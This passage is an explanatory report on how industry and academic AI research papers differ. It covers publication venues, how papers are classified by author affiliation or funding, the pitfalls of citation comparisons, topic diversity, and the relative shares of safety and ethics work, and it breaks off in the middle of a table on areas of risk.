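# Industry and Academic AI Research Papers: Differences in Topic, Values and Impact

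## How AI research is published and who produces it

Research papers on artificial intelligence (AI) come mainly from companies, universities and public research institutes. Researchers who compare these papers classify them by affiliation, the employer listed under each author's name. An industry paper has only company authors, an academic paper has only authors from universities or public research institutes, and a mixed paper has at least one of each. Researchers apply these labels in slightly different ways, but they ask similar questions about whether companies and universities work on different subjects, whether their authors present different qualities as merits, and whose papers other scientists cite more.

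People care who produces AI research because companies hold most of the computing power, large datasets and highly paid researchers, and critics fear that this lets them steer the field. Eastwood's *Study: Industry now dominates AI research* quotes Nur Ahmed, then a postdoctoral researcher at MIT, on how that could happen without anyone giving orders. Companies set the benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare AI systems, and younger researchers then work towards those benchmarks "instead of thinking about things differently". Subjects with public value but little profit, such as public health or bias in AI models, would get less attention. Ahmed's colleague Neil Thompson adds that an outsider who wants to audit a company's model for fairness may need money to build a second model for comparison. Thompson does not blame the companies, though, and points out that their research also brings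 cheaper and better products.

Differences in resources between companies and universities may not carry over to their research. If company papers closely resemble academic ones, critics have less to worry about, at least in published work. The comparison starts with where the papers appear.

### Where AI research appears

In most sciences the journal article is the main form of publication. AI researchers give at least as much weight to a handful of annual conferences, where, much as with journals, authors submit full papers, other researchers review them, and the organisers accept or reject them. The organisers of one such conference, NeurIPS (2025), received 21,575 submissions, accepted 5,290 of them (about one in four), and needed 21,921 technical reviewers. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, counted 1,206 papers at five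 leading conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. This tenfold increase slightly overstates the growth, because one of the five did not meet in 2014.

Journals still publish more AI papers overall than conferences do, but the size of the gap is unclear. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey of the field, counts about 258,000 AI publications in computer science for 2024 and puts the journal share at 62.8%. But the accompanying chart shows 124,000 journal papers, 62,000 conference papers and 62,500 preprints, which makes the journal share a little under half. The chart is the safer guide, because the text's shares of 62.8% for journals and 23.8% for conferences would leave only about 35,000 publications, too few to include 62,500 preprints.

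A preprint is a paper that its authors put online without waiting for reviewers. Most AI preprints go to arXiv, a free server where volunteer moderators screen submissions but do not peer-review them. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and attributes the rise partly to AI writing and research tools. On October 1, 2026, arXiv introduced a new stopgap limit on how many papers each submitter may send in. Submissions still reached a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

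Those totals cover every subject on the server, including physics and mathematics. In *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) collected 12,520 preprints from arXiv's AI category for 2021 and 44,832 for 2025. Some of that growth is new research and some is faster writing, and nobody has a precise way to separate the two. Paper counts from the last couple of years are therefore a less reliable measure of research effort than earlier counts.

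When a company releases a model, it also often publishes a technical report, a long document on the model and its test scores that doesn't need outside review. Sometimes it publishes only a blog post. Meta put its report on the language model LLaMA on arXiv, and OpenAI put its GPT-4 report on its own website. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) cites these two reports as a reason to be cautious about conference data. The share of papers with industry funding at top AI conferences fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022, but companies may have published their work elsewhere. They also leave some of their work unpublished.

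### Who writes the papers and who builds the models

Most AI papers come from universities. Stanford HAI attributes 68.1% of 2024 AI publications to academia, 12.4% to government institutions, 11.5% to industry and 4.6% to nonprofits. These shares exclude the many publications with no known affiliation. The underlying database lacks even a country for 39.3% of that year's AI publications.

Bouchard's *The Rise of Hybrid AI Papers* uses the same database, OpenAlex, with data up to 2024, but its figures look quite different: 86% academic, 8% mixed, 2% company-only and 3% other. It is a short piece of data journalism and deserves less weight than a full study. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the papers are classified, since Bouchard counts mixed papers separately and has no category for government. Counting both mixed and company-only papers, companies contributed to about 10%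 of AI papers, which is close to Stanford's 11.5%.

At the most selective AI conferences, 38% of papers had at least one industry co-author in 2020, up from 22% in 2000, according to a count that Ahmed, Thompson and Muntasir Wahed published in *Science* in 2023. Company researchers appear several times as often in these papers as in the AI literature as a whole.

According to *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), the share of machine learning papers that involved industry collaboration dropped to 11.4% for 2020–2024, although most other subfields showed an upward trend over time. Companies could still have published more papers every year, because conference output grew so fast.

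On arXiv, too, academic institutions post the most AI preprints, and Maganur and Kejriwal find that company and academic authors collaborate less than they would by chance. In a hypothetical case where one AI author in five worked for a company and teams of four formed at random, about 59% of teams would include both company and academic authors. Maganur and Kejriwal compare actual collaboration with a baseline of this kind and find it well below the baseline in every major subfield. They suggest that the cost of building generative AI may be part of the reason. That is possible, but people in any field mostly write papers with close colleagues, whatever the research costs, so a result below the baseline is to be expected. A change over time in collaboration relative to the baseline would be better evidence for their explanation.

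Companies, by contrast, build most of the leading models. Stanford HAI counts 95 notable AI models for 2025, of which companies built 87 (91.6%). Companies and universities jointly built five, universities alone built one, and other organisations built two. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together account for 42. Stanford's web summary of the chapter, *Research and Development* (2026), also puts industry's share above 90%, though its country counts differ: 59 American and 35 Chinese models, compared with 50 and 30 in the full report.

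The list of models comes from Epoch AI, a research group whose staff pick models by hand for advancing the state of the art, for historical significance or for high citation rates, so it does not cover every model. According to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication*, a model counts as a collaboration only if at least 30% of its authors come from each side. A company model with one university author in five would not qualify. Looser rules would move a few models into the joint column but would not add many university models.

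Companies build the leading AI models, but they have not recently produced most of the most-cited papers. Stanford's list of the 100 most-cited AI publications of each year has 17 from industry in 2021, 19 in 2022 and six in 2024, and academia leads throughout. The list counts joint papers separately. Google authors appear on seven of the 2024 papers, so at least one of those must be joint work.

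Companies produce about 24% of American AI publications and 18% of Chinese ones, according to Stanford's figures, and government institutions produce another 25% of China's. Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026) is a Chinese news report on a survey by the Sino-Singapore AI Association and Singapore Management University, which covered 118,000 papers from early 2025 to early 2026. Consistent with Stanford's figures, it describes universities and public institutes as the backbone of AI research in mainland China, with company influence concentrated in a few leading firms and new laboratories. It describes American company researchers as present across a wider range of work.

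### How companies pulled ahead

The *Science* article by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson is the usual starting point for this history. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, a summary from MIT IDE, the group where Ahmed and Thompson worked, explains that companies came to dominate computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers, and then gained influence over publications, models and benchmarks. This followed the rise of deep learning, the training of large neural networks on a great deal of data, which favors organizations that can pay for more of these resources.

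In 2004, 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went to work in industry. By 2020, almost 70% did. Companies also hired AI professors away from universities at about eight times the 2006 rate. The evidence on computing power is less direct. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson use the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, as a stand-in, and find that industry's image classification models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones in 2021. They also compare the $1.5 billion that US government agencies outside defence allocated to AI in 2021 with the more than $340 billion that industry spent worldwide. This sets one government against companies in every country, so a like-for-like ratio would be smaller, though still large.

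As resources shifted to industry, so did leading results. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Across 20 benchmarks, companies, alone or with universities, had the leading model 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020. In 2000, companies contributed to only 22% of papers at leading conferences. Eastwood's statement that academia and industry split AI research "fairly evenly" until the early 2000s therefore does not describe the papers, though it may fairly describe who led on what.

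In Eastwood's account, Thompson argues that AI research is harder to divide between universities and companies than pharmaceutical research, where universities look for new drug targets at manageable cost and companies pay for clinical trials. A new version of ChatGPT builds on the whole existing model, and universities can neither access that model nor afford one like it. The *Science* article adds the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google researchers developed it in 2017 as basic research, and companies were using it in their models almost immediately. Whoever dominates applied work therefore also gains influence over basic work. The three researchers make fairly modest requests of governments. They set no target for academia's share of research, but want universities to keep enough capability to audit company models and build alternatives.

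### Citations, averages and causes

Most claims about impact rest on citations. A paper's citation count is the number of later papers that list it as a reference. The count measures attention, because scientists cite work they disagree with or that everyone else cites, as well as work they build on. Counts also take years to build up, so Stanford's list of the most-cited papers can still change for recent years.

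Citation counts are very skewed: most papers get few and a handful get thousands. Imagine ten papers with 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 17 and 960 citations. Their mean is 100, but their median, or midpoint, is 3.5. Without the most-cited paper, the mean would drop to about 4.4 and the median only to 3. The meaning of a claim that company papers get several times the citations of academic papers therefore depends on which average it uses. A large gap in means may come from a few famous papers, while a gap in medians reflects a difference between typical papers. Bouchard compared medians and found company-only and mixed papers ahead of academic ones in every period, with mixed papers slightly in front over the last ten years.

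Even a solid gap in median citations shows only that company authorship and citations are correlated. The causal claim is that the same researchers with the same idea would have received fewer citations had they worked at a university. Nobody can observe that directly, so any estimate of the effect depends on which papers one compares.

The main risk in comparing citations of company and academic papers is a confounder, something that affects both who writes a paper and how many citations it gets. For example, if companies hire mostly people who work on language models, and papers on language models get more citations whoever writes them, company papers would be cited more on average even if the company contributed nothing. Comparing only the language model papers from each group avoids this problem.

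A mediator is something the company changes that in turn affects citations, so it should not be controlled for when measuring the company's full effect. For example, a researcher who joins a company may get access to far more computing power, run a larger experiment and write a widely cited paper. An analyst who compares only papers with equal computing power removes this part of the company's effect and may wrongly conclude that working at a company makes no difference.

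A researcher's topic can be either a confounder or a mediator. It is a confounder if a company hired the researcher for their existing work on language models, and a mediator if the company moved them onto language models after they arrived. A table of papers, authors and citation counts looks the same in both cases, so an analyst also needs to know what the researcher was working on before joining the company.

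## How a paper is labelled industry or academic

Researchers who compare company papers with university papers can rarely sort tens or hundreds of thousands of them by hand. Instead, they match each author's affiliation to an organisation, classify it as a company or a university, and apply a rule that combines the affiliations into one label for the paper. In one large set of papers on language technology, the industry share is under 3% by one common rule and over 27% by another.

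### Matching names to organisations

Most studies take affiliations from a bibliographic database, which records each paper's authors, their employers and the works it cites. Two examples are Scopus, which is commercial, and OpenAlex, which is free and continues the data of the discontinued Microsoft Academic Graph. No database is complete. For example, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* covers ten top conferences but not NeurIPS, because its version of Scopus did not include it.

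In *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*, Färber and Tampakis (2023) report what they lost at each step. They began with about 520,000 AI papers from the Microsoft Academic Graph. The Graph listed no employer for more than half of the authors, which left about a quarter of the papers without a usable affiliation. Färber and Tampakis then looked up the remaining affiliations in GRID, a directory of more than 100,000 research organisations that gives the type of each one. About 20% of the authors with an affiliation had no match in GRID. After these steps, 315,000 papers remained, roughly 60% of the original set.

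GRID has eight types of organisation, and Färber and Tampakis used two: companies and "education", meaning institutions that can grant degrees. Of the 7,700 organisations in their data, about 5,500 were in education and 530 were companies. Excluding the rest, such as hospitals and government laboratories, reduced the number of papers to 230,000. Their academic group is narrower than usual because it leaves out public research institutes that don't grant degrees. The choice can also mislabel papers, since one written jointly by a company and a government laboratory would look like pure industry work.

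Finally, they kept only journal and conference papers from 2012 onwards, partly because patents and other documents made up over a third of the company records in the database. This left about 72,000 academic papers, 3,800 mixed papers and 1,500 industry papers. Only 18 papers had an author with a dual affiliation, which is implausibly few in a field where well-known professors also work for companies. The database probably seldom recorded a second employer.

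Some researchers read affiliations from the papers themselves instead of using a database. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) did this in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, which covers natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language. They downloaded 66,924 papers from the online archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), converted the files to text, and searched the affiliations for certain strings. "Ltd", "GmbH" or a brand name such as Uber indicated a company, and "University" indicated an academic institution. These patterns classified 99.62% of affiliations, but that figure measures coverage, not accuracy. The word "Corporation", for instance, also appears in the name of the MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit.

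Bosten and Kleinberg dropped 3,687 papers with missing or garbled affiliations. They dropped another 663 with more than 100 references or authors, to remove badly converted files and leftover conference volumes. This filter could also remove real papers by very large teams, which are often company teams. After these and other exclusions, they had 58,687 papers.

If such errors are random, they put some company papers in the academic group and vice versa, so the two groups look more alike than they are. The effect of missing papers is harder to judge, because nobody knows whether the 40% that Färber and Tampakis lost resembled the papers they kept.

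### One paper under seven rules

Suppose a paper lists four authors in this order: Ana and Ben, who work at a university; Chen, who has a dual affiliation; and Dana, who works at a company. In the acknowledgements, they thank a national science agency for a grant and mention no company. The rules that researchers use, or could use, give this paper several different labels.

| Rule | How it works | Result |
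|---|---|---|
| Any company author | One company affiliation is enough | Industry |
| All company authors | Every author must work for a company | Not industry |
| Three classes | Papers with both kinds of author get their own class | Mixed |
| Company share | Average over authors; a dual affiliation counts as half | 0.375 |
| First author | Ana's employer decides | Academic |
| Last author | Dana's employer decides | Industry |
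| Company funding | The acknowledgements must name a company | Not company-funded |

The company share is (0 + 0 + 0.5 + 1) / 4 = 0.375 if Chen counts as half a company author. If Chen counts as a full company author, the share rises to 0.5, and if the database lists only Chen's university post, it falls to 0.25. If the database also had no employer listed for Dana, the paper would count as academic under every rule in the table.

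The any-author rule is simple and catches every visible company link, but it groups a paper with one company author out of ten with a paper written entirely inside Google. The all-author rule has the opposite fault, because it counts Dana's paper as "not industry" and groups it with the university papers. Using three classes avoids both problems and allows a clean comparison between industry and academic papers, though the industry group can become very small. The company share keeps the most information, but it treats all four authors as equal contributors. Rules based on the first or last author are meant to correct for this, since in AI the first author has usually done most of the work and the last often leads the group, but they fail when a team lists its names alphabetically.

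The share of NLP papers labelled industry depends heavily on whether one company author is enough or all authors must work for companies. Of the 58,687 papers in Bosten and Kleinberg's data, 16,226 (27.65%) had at least one company author, but only 1,574 (2.68%) had company authors alone. About 90% of the company-linked papers also had an author from somewhere else. Bosten and Kleinberg use "industry" for the larger group. They say in their discussion that one NLP paper in three contains a conflict of interest. That fits recent years, including the peak of 36% in 2022, but not the whole period from 2000 to 2024.

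The funding rule instead looks at who paid for the research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* used 78,333 funder names that Scopus had extracted, mainly from acknowledgements. The researchers checked the 4,206 most frequent names by hand and counted as companies those that were neither public nor non-profit. They then used approximate text matching to find the same company names among the rest. This kind of matching can mislabel funders. For example, the study's own acknowledgements include the VW Foundation, a non-profit independent of the carmaker, which a search for the carmaker's name alone could easily count as a company.

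By this rule, about 10% of papers at the ten conferences had company funding in 2018–2022, far below the 27.65% in NLP. The different periods and fields explain little of this difference. The funding study's NLP papers come from the two leading conferences, ACL and EMNLP, and about 11% of them acknowledged company money. In Bosten and Kleinberg's data for 2000–2024, 32% of ACL papers and 35% of EMNLP papers had a company author. Company involvement has grown over time, so a comparison limited to 2018–2022 would probably show a wider difference.

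The researchers treat their funding figure as a lower bound because authors sometimes forget or omit a funder. A bigger reason for the low count is probably that people don't usually thank their employer for their salary, so a paper written entirely by company staff may name no funder. It would then be counted among the "non-funded" papers, which make up about 40% of the total. The funding study finds that company-funded papers are cited more than the others, but an affiliation study would pick out a different set of company papers.

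### Company ties on the academic side

An author who lists only a university may still have a company grant, free computing time, or a past internship or job in industry. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) tried to count such ties among the 267 research professors in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, using what the professors had published about themselves online. They counted 14 companies as Big Tech: ten American ones (Apple, Microsoft, Google, Facebook, Amazon, IBM, Intel, Nvidia, OpenAI and Uber), Alibaba and Huawei from China, Samsung from South Korea, and the Canadian start-up Element AI.

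Of the 149 professors whose funding could be established, 77 (52%) had received a grant or award from one of these companies. When any financial tie at any time was counted, including PhD funding, internships, consulting and previous jobs, the figure rose to 125 of 148 (84%). Among professors who had written at least one paper on AI ethics, it was 32 of 33.

These percentages leave out more than 100 of the 267 people because their records were unclear. If none of those people had a tie, the 84% would fall to 47%, and if all of them did, it would rise to 91%. In the breakdown of AI professors by university, the rows for Stanford and Berkeley mistakenly repeat the numbers for ethics researchers. The overall totals still add up if one works out the missing rows from the other figures.

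The broad measure, however, gives the same weight to an internship fifteen years ago and a large current grant. The four universities are also among the richest in the field and attract more company money than most, and Abdalla and Abdalla say their results do not extend to all academics. They compare Big Tech with the tobacco companies that paid for health research, but they don't claim that technology companies intend to distort research. They think money and repeated contact can do this without anyone intending it.

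They also checked opinion articles about AI and society in *Nature* and *Science* and found that 10 of 17 (59%) had at least one author with a past or present tie. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* later reported this as 59% of papers on the subject in "top AI journals", but 17 articles in two general science journals can't support such a broad claim.

Universities can also push their staff towards companies before any company funds them. Between May 2022 and March 2023, Berman, Williams and Cohen (2024), in *A study of industry influence in the field of AI research*, interviewed 90 academics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia who belonged to university research networks with "AI" in their branding. The academics described public funders and universities that reward "impactful" research, which in practice means applied work with outside partners,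 and careers so insecure that a good relationship with industry was a form of insurance. Some had changed their research to suit companies, while others had only changed how they described it. The study does not report how many did either, and people in AI-branded networks may be keener on partnerships than their colleagues, so it is better evidence of how the pressure works than of how common it is.

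A paper's affiliations and acknowledgements can miss ties to companies. Torres (2026), in *No. 031*, a newsletter on AI and science, describes a $15 million programme that the Simons Foundation, a non-profit funder, set up in October 2026 to help mathematicians deal with AI. Anthropic and OpenAI contribute cash, tools and computing power, but a mathematician who thanks only the foundation would appear to have non-profit funding. Contracts with outside testers can also matter. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, relays a report that Anthropic and OpenAI, worried about trade secrets, had sought significant control over what outside testers of their models may publish. Those testers' papers would not list either company as an affiliation, because the testers do not work for them.

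Hidden company ties usually make the difference between industry and academic papers look smaller than it is. Suppose 60% of company papers are about language models, against 30% of papers by academics with no company tie. If a third of the papers labelled academic come from researchers with hidden ties who choose topics as company researchers do, 40% of the papers labelled academic will be about language models. The measured gap will be 20 points instead of 30.

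Companies may give grants to professors who are already widely cited. Relabelling those professors' papers as industry papers would then widen the citation gap between industry and academic papers, even if the grants had no effect on citations. An analyst who corrects for hidden ties to companies therefore needs to know when each tie began, which almost no dataset records.

Better disclosure would help. Bosten and Kleinberg point out that the ACL does not require authors to declare conflicts of interest, although academic journals ask the same people to do so. They suggest adding a statement or a checkbox to the submission process. By their definition, a company affiliation is a conflict even if it never affects the author's judgement, so ticking the box would not imply bias. Abdalla and Abdalla think disclosure only shows that a problem exists, and they would rather end or sharply limit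 the financial relationships with companies. This would be hard on researchers who study company systems, and they concede that critical work is nearly impossible unless companies grant access. They would like the law to force companies to open their systems to unaffiliated academics.

### When the author is a company or a model

All of these rules assume that authors are people with employers, which is no longer always true. Computational Complexity's blog post *Authorship in the AI Age* (May 2026) discusses a mathematics paper on the Erdős unit distance problem whose only listed author is "OpenAI". Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, had told the blog that the result belonged to the whole company and that it would be wrong to single out the few people who prompted the model and checked the proof.

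The blog compares this to the physics paper that confirmed the Higgs boson, which has "ATLAS Collaboration" on the author line but names nearly three thousand people at the end. A human reader would readily label the OpenAI paper as industry. A program that looks for affiliations might find none and drop the paper, or might record a single author.

Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) reports that OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author. *What does generative AI mean for science?*, by Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett, describes a February 2026 preprint by four theoretical physicists and Kevin Weil of OpenAI, who is listed "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2. Counting Weil as an author gives the preprint a company share of 0.2 and makes it industry under the any-author rule, even though he is listed to represent a model.

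Most publishers don't allow AI authors. They follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which holds that an AI tool cannot take responsibility for a paper. The Association for Computing Machinery, a major computer science publisher, requires each author to be "an identifiable human being", as Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* notes. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, also reserves credit for humans. Papers signed by a company or a model will therefore mostly appear as preprints or on company websites. An early example from AI research is OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which lists only "OpenAI" as its author.

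Human authors who use a company's model are much more common. Abrishami reports in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* that the share of arXiv mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution. Computational Complexity argues that a model becomes a tool once its maker has released it, so outside users should disclose what it did but need not add the company as an author. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, also asks for disclosure instead of authorship. This is a sensible way to assign credit, but it means a university mathematician can get the main idea of a proof from a company's model and still publish a paper that counts as purely academic under every rule in the table.

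Counting papers has become harder too. In October 2026, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two new papers a month. Avasthi (2026), who opposes the limit, notes that rejected papers count towards it and that submissions to arXiv's AI category had grown more than sixfold in two years. Boboris writes that September's submissions alone produced almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

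The limit of two papers a month applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns. Ten colleagues could submit 20 papers a month between them. Big company laboratories and university groups can do this easily, but a researcher who works alone can't. If the company share of arXiv papers changes after October 2026, part of the change may come from who has enough colleagues to share the submitting.

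## What company papers are about

The main studies agree that papers with company authors concentrate on language, vision, search and the computing that large models need. University papers cover a wider range of topics and include most of the work on health, law and social harm. The studies disagree about how much companies publish on safety, mostly because they define safety differently.

### Four ways to sort papers by topic

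The easiest way to sort papers by topic is to use the tags they already have. Researchers who post on arXiv pick a category such as Computation and Language, and OpenAlex assigns topics automatically. Tags cover every paper, but they are coarse and can stop matching the subject they name. For example, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, found that topics typical of arXiv's category for neural and evolutionary computing became less prominent in the 2010s, just as neural networks came to dominate the field. They suggest that researchers developed many of the new techniques in vision and language, which have their own categories.

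Keyword counts tally papers that contain chosen words in the title, abstract or full text. Anyone can check and repeat them, but they miss papers that use other words and include papers that use the chosen words in another sense. Movva, Balachandar and colleagues (2023), in *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research*, searched 418,000 preprints in computer science and statistics for twelve terms, including "language model", "BERT" and "ChatGPT", and found 16,979 papers. They left out "Claude" because it brought up too many unrelated papers. One of them read a random sample of 169 of the papers found and judged 153 clearly relevant, 15 somewhat relevant and one irrelevant. So the search caught few irrelevant papers, but this check can't measure how many relevant ones it missed.

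A topic model groups papers by the language they use, without starting from a list of topics. Movva and colleagues used a program to convert each abstract into a list of numbers, so that similar abstracts had similar numbers, and then divided the papers into 40 clusters. GPT-4 proposed a name for each cluster, and the researchers corrected the names after reading samples. They also chose the number of clusters. With 30 instead of 40, papers on stereotypes in language models fell into the same group as papers on detecting hate speech, which would make it harder to tell whether companies study the faults of their own models.

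Finally, a person or a language model can read each paper, or at least its abstract, and assign it to a category with a written definition. This method comes closest to what a careful reader would do, but the results depend heavily on the definitions. They also depend on whether a paper can have more than one label, since a paper on racial bias in medical chatbots belongs under both ethics and health.

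### How narrow company research is

Klinger and colleagues carried out the first large comparison. They downloaded all 1.84 million preprints posted on arXiv up to August 2020. They counted as AI research the nearly 89,000 papers in four AI categories, plus papers in other categories that used the same vocabulary unusually often, and labelled papers by the any-author rule. Their topic model found 750 topics, of which they discarded 193, mostly clusters of stock academic phrases.

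They wanted to measure thematic diversity, meaning how widely a set of papers spreads over topics and how far apart those topics are. They worried that AI was settling on deep learning too early, much as carmakers settled on the combustion engine, and that switching would be hard if its faults proved serious. They also point out that neural networks were a minority interest for decades before they succeeded.

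They used three measures. Balance looks only at how evenly papers are spread over topics. Weitzman diversity looks only at how different the topics are from each other, however few papers each one has. Rao–Stirling diversity combines the two. For every pair of topics, one multiplies the share of papers on the first topic, the share on the second, and the distance between them, and then adds up the results:

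D = sum over all pairs of (share of topic i × share of topic j × distance between i and j)

Klinger and colleagues treat two topics as close if they often occur in the same papers. Suppose set A is 70% language models, 20% machine translation and 10% medical imaging, and set B is 40% language models, 30% machine translation and 30% medical imaging.

| Pair of topics | Distance | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|---|
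| 1 and 2 | 0.2 | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.9 | 0.063 | 0.108 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.8 | 0.016 | 0.072 |
| Rao–Stirling diversity | | 0.107 | 0.204 |

Set B scores almost twice as high, mainly because it has three times the share of medical imaging, which is far from the other two topics. Weitzman diversity would be the same for both sets, since they contain the same three topics. Some researchers count each pair twice, once in each order, which doubles every score but doesn't change how the sets compare.

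A small set of papers can look narrow by chance. If a field had 100 equally popular topics and every author picked one at random, a thousand papers would cover practically all of them, but 50 papers would cover only about 40, even though their authors had the same interests. This most affects measures that depend on which topics are present, such as Weitzman's. Rao–Stirling diversity is much less affected. If each paper has one topic and the distances between topics are fixed, a random sample of 50 papers scores on average only 2% below the field it comes from.

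Companies write far fewer papers than universities, so Klinger and colleagues compared samples of equal size. They drew 1,000 papers with company authors and 1,000 without, all from after 2015, and repeated this 30 times for three versions of each of three diversity measures. The company papers were less diverse on all nine versions.

Their other test, which compares individual organisations, is weaker than it looks. They compared 188 organisations with at least 75 AI papers each, estimating whether companies were narrower in 2018–2020 than other organisations that published equally often. Their table marks the company effect as statistically significant in all 18 versions of the test. But a significant effect should have a t-value beyond about 2 in either direction, and the t-values printed below the estimates reach that level in only five versions.

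Nine of the 18 versions also include an adjustment for each organisation. No company in the data became a university between 2018 and 2020, so these adjustments account for whatever sets companies apart, and the remaining company effect has no clear meaning. In the other nine versions, only two results pass.

Company papers as a group cover a narrower range of topics than other papers, but an individual company is not clearly narrower than a university of similar output. Both can be true if companies mostly work on the same topics while universities differ from one another. Some universities also closely resemble companies. The organisations with the narrowest range of topics in the data include MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon as well as Google and Microsoft, though the estimates for single organisations are very uncertain.

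Companies were over-represented in language, vision, information retrieval (the technology behind search and recommendations) and distributed computing (spreading work over many machines). Their typical topics included recommender systems, advertising, deep reinforcement learning and making better use of graphics processors, the chips used to train neural networks. Universities were over-represented in medical scans, patient care, epidemics, law and ethics, and in older methods that need less data and computing power. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that Färber and Tampakis, who used journal and conference papers instead of preprints, also found companies concentrated in fields that deep learning had changed, such as vision and language.

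Research on self-driving vehicles leaned towards universities, although the subject is commercial and expensive. This may be because carmakers post less of their work on arXiv.

### Research on language models

Movva and colleagues studied papers from January 2018 to September 2023, which includes the first months after ChatGPT's release. About 32% of the papers with a known affiliation had a company author. To compare topics, they excluded papers with both company and academic authors.

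Company papers were two to three times as likely as academic papers to be about general methods, especially new model designs and ways of making models more efficient. They were also more often about speech recognition and search. Academic papers more often applied models to legal documents, social media and hate speech, and more often studied biases and harms. They were about three times as likely as company papers to fall into a cluster on applications and benchmark tests.

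The 50 most-cited papers of 2023 show a similar division of labour. Of the 23 that introduced a newly trained model, 19 had a company author, while 12 of the 17 that evaluated existing models had an academic author. The numbers are small and the researchers classified the papers by hand, but the pattern is what one would expect if companies can afford to train large models and universities mostly can't.

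Movva and colleagues found that mixed papers, which have both industry and academic authors, covered topics similar to those of industry papers. They ranked topics by how over-represented each was in each group, then calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The correlation was 0.66 between mixed and industry papers, and −0.87 between mixed and academic papers.

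The size of these correlations is partly an effect of the method. Over-representation is measured relative to all papers, so if academic papers, the largest group, have an above-average share on hate speech, the other groups combined must have a below-average share. This pushes the academic ranking towards the reverse of the others even when the underlying shares differ only a little. It is still credible that mixed papers lean towards company topics. Movva and colleagues suggest this is because many of these papers come from PhD students on company internships, where the company has more say in the topic. Whether a researcher's topics change after they start working with a company is a separate question, which needs data on the same person over time.

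The four largest technology publishers, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, accounted for 19.3% of language model papers before 2023 and 13.0% in 2023. As with the falling industry share in machine learning, this does not necessarily mean that they wrote fewer papers. Half of the first authors in 2023 had never posted a paper on language processing before. Many of these newcomers came from fields such as software engineering and security and tended to apply language models to those fields, which widened the range of academic work.

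Poleg's *Corporate Participation in AI Research by Topic* covers more recent years. It compares twelve AI topics in OpenAlex between 2016–2020 and 2021–2025, also counting a paper as a company paper if any author has a company affiliation. Company participation differs sharply between topics and has not risen uniformly. The comparison has two weaknesses. Poleg chose the twelve largest topics in the later period, which leaves out subjects that have shrunk, and OpenAlex sometimes revises its tags and affiliations, which can look like a change in research.

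### Safety, ethics and governance

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) uses a collection of 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 to compare five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. It credits each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors. Strauss, Moure and colleagues belong to a project that campaigns for AI companies to disclose more.

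Strauss and colleagues counted 1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers. Google, including DeepMind, accounts for 969 of the company papers, so the company results mostly describe Google. Meta has only 64, which is implausibly few for one of the field's largest publishers. The researchers collected papers from the websites of OpenAI and Anthropic but not from Meta's.

To find papers on safety and reliability, the researchers searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias", "evaluation" and "testing". A language model then checked the matches, which left 1,178 papers, and sorted each into one of eight categories: testing and evaluation, alignment, risks after deployment, ethics and bias, the safety of AI agents, interpretability, policy and governance, and privacy and security.

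Safety and reliability papers made up 16% of the companies' generative AI papers and 12% of the universities'. Calculating these shares from the paper's first table gives about 18% and 13%, because its row for all generative AI papers leaves out the safety papers.

The definition of alignment probably explains part of the companies' lead. Alignment usually means making AI systems act as people intend, and Strauss and colleagues include making them functional and helpful. A paper on getting a chatbot to follow instructions better would therefore count as safety research, though the company would have wanted that improvement anyway. Company work is most concentrated in alignment and testing.

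Universities lead on ethics and bias, and Strauss and colleagues conclude that only academics still pay attention to the subject. Their study puts each paper in only one category, which may exaggerate the difference, since a company paper on reducing bias during training could be counted under alignment. They also note that companies increasingly treat bias as part of a model's "personality", to be dealt with before release.

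Their main complaint is that neither group does much work on what happens after a product reaches users. They searched for terms related to eight areas of risk and found them in 6% of academic papers and 4% of company papers. The table gives the number of papers in each area and the share of each group's output, calculated from their totals.

| Area of risk | Academic papers | Share | Company papers | Share |
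|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 53 | 1.5% | 9 | 0.6% |
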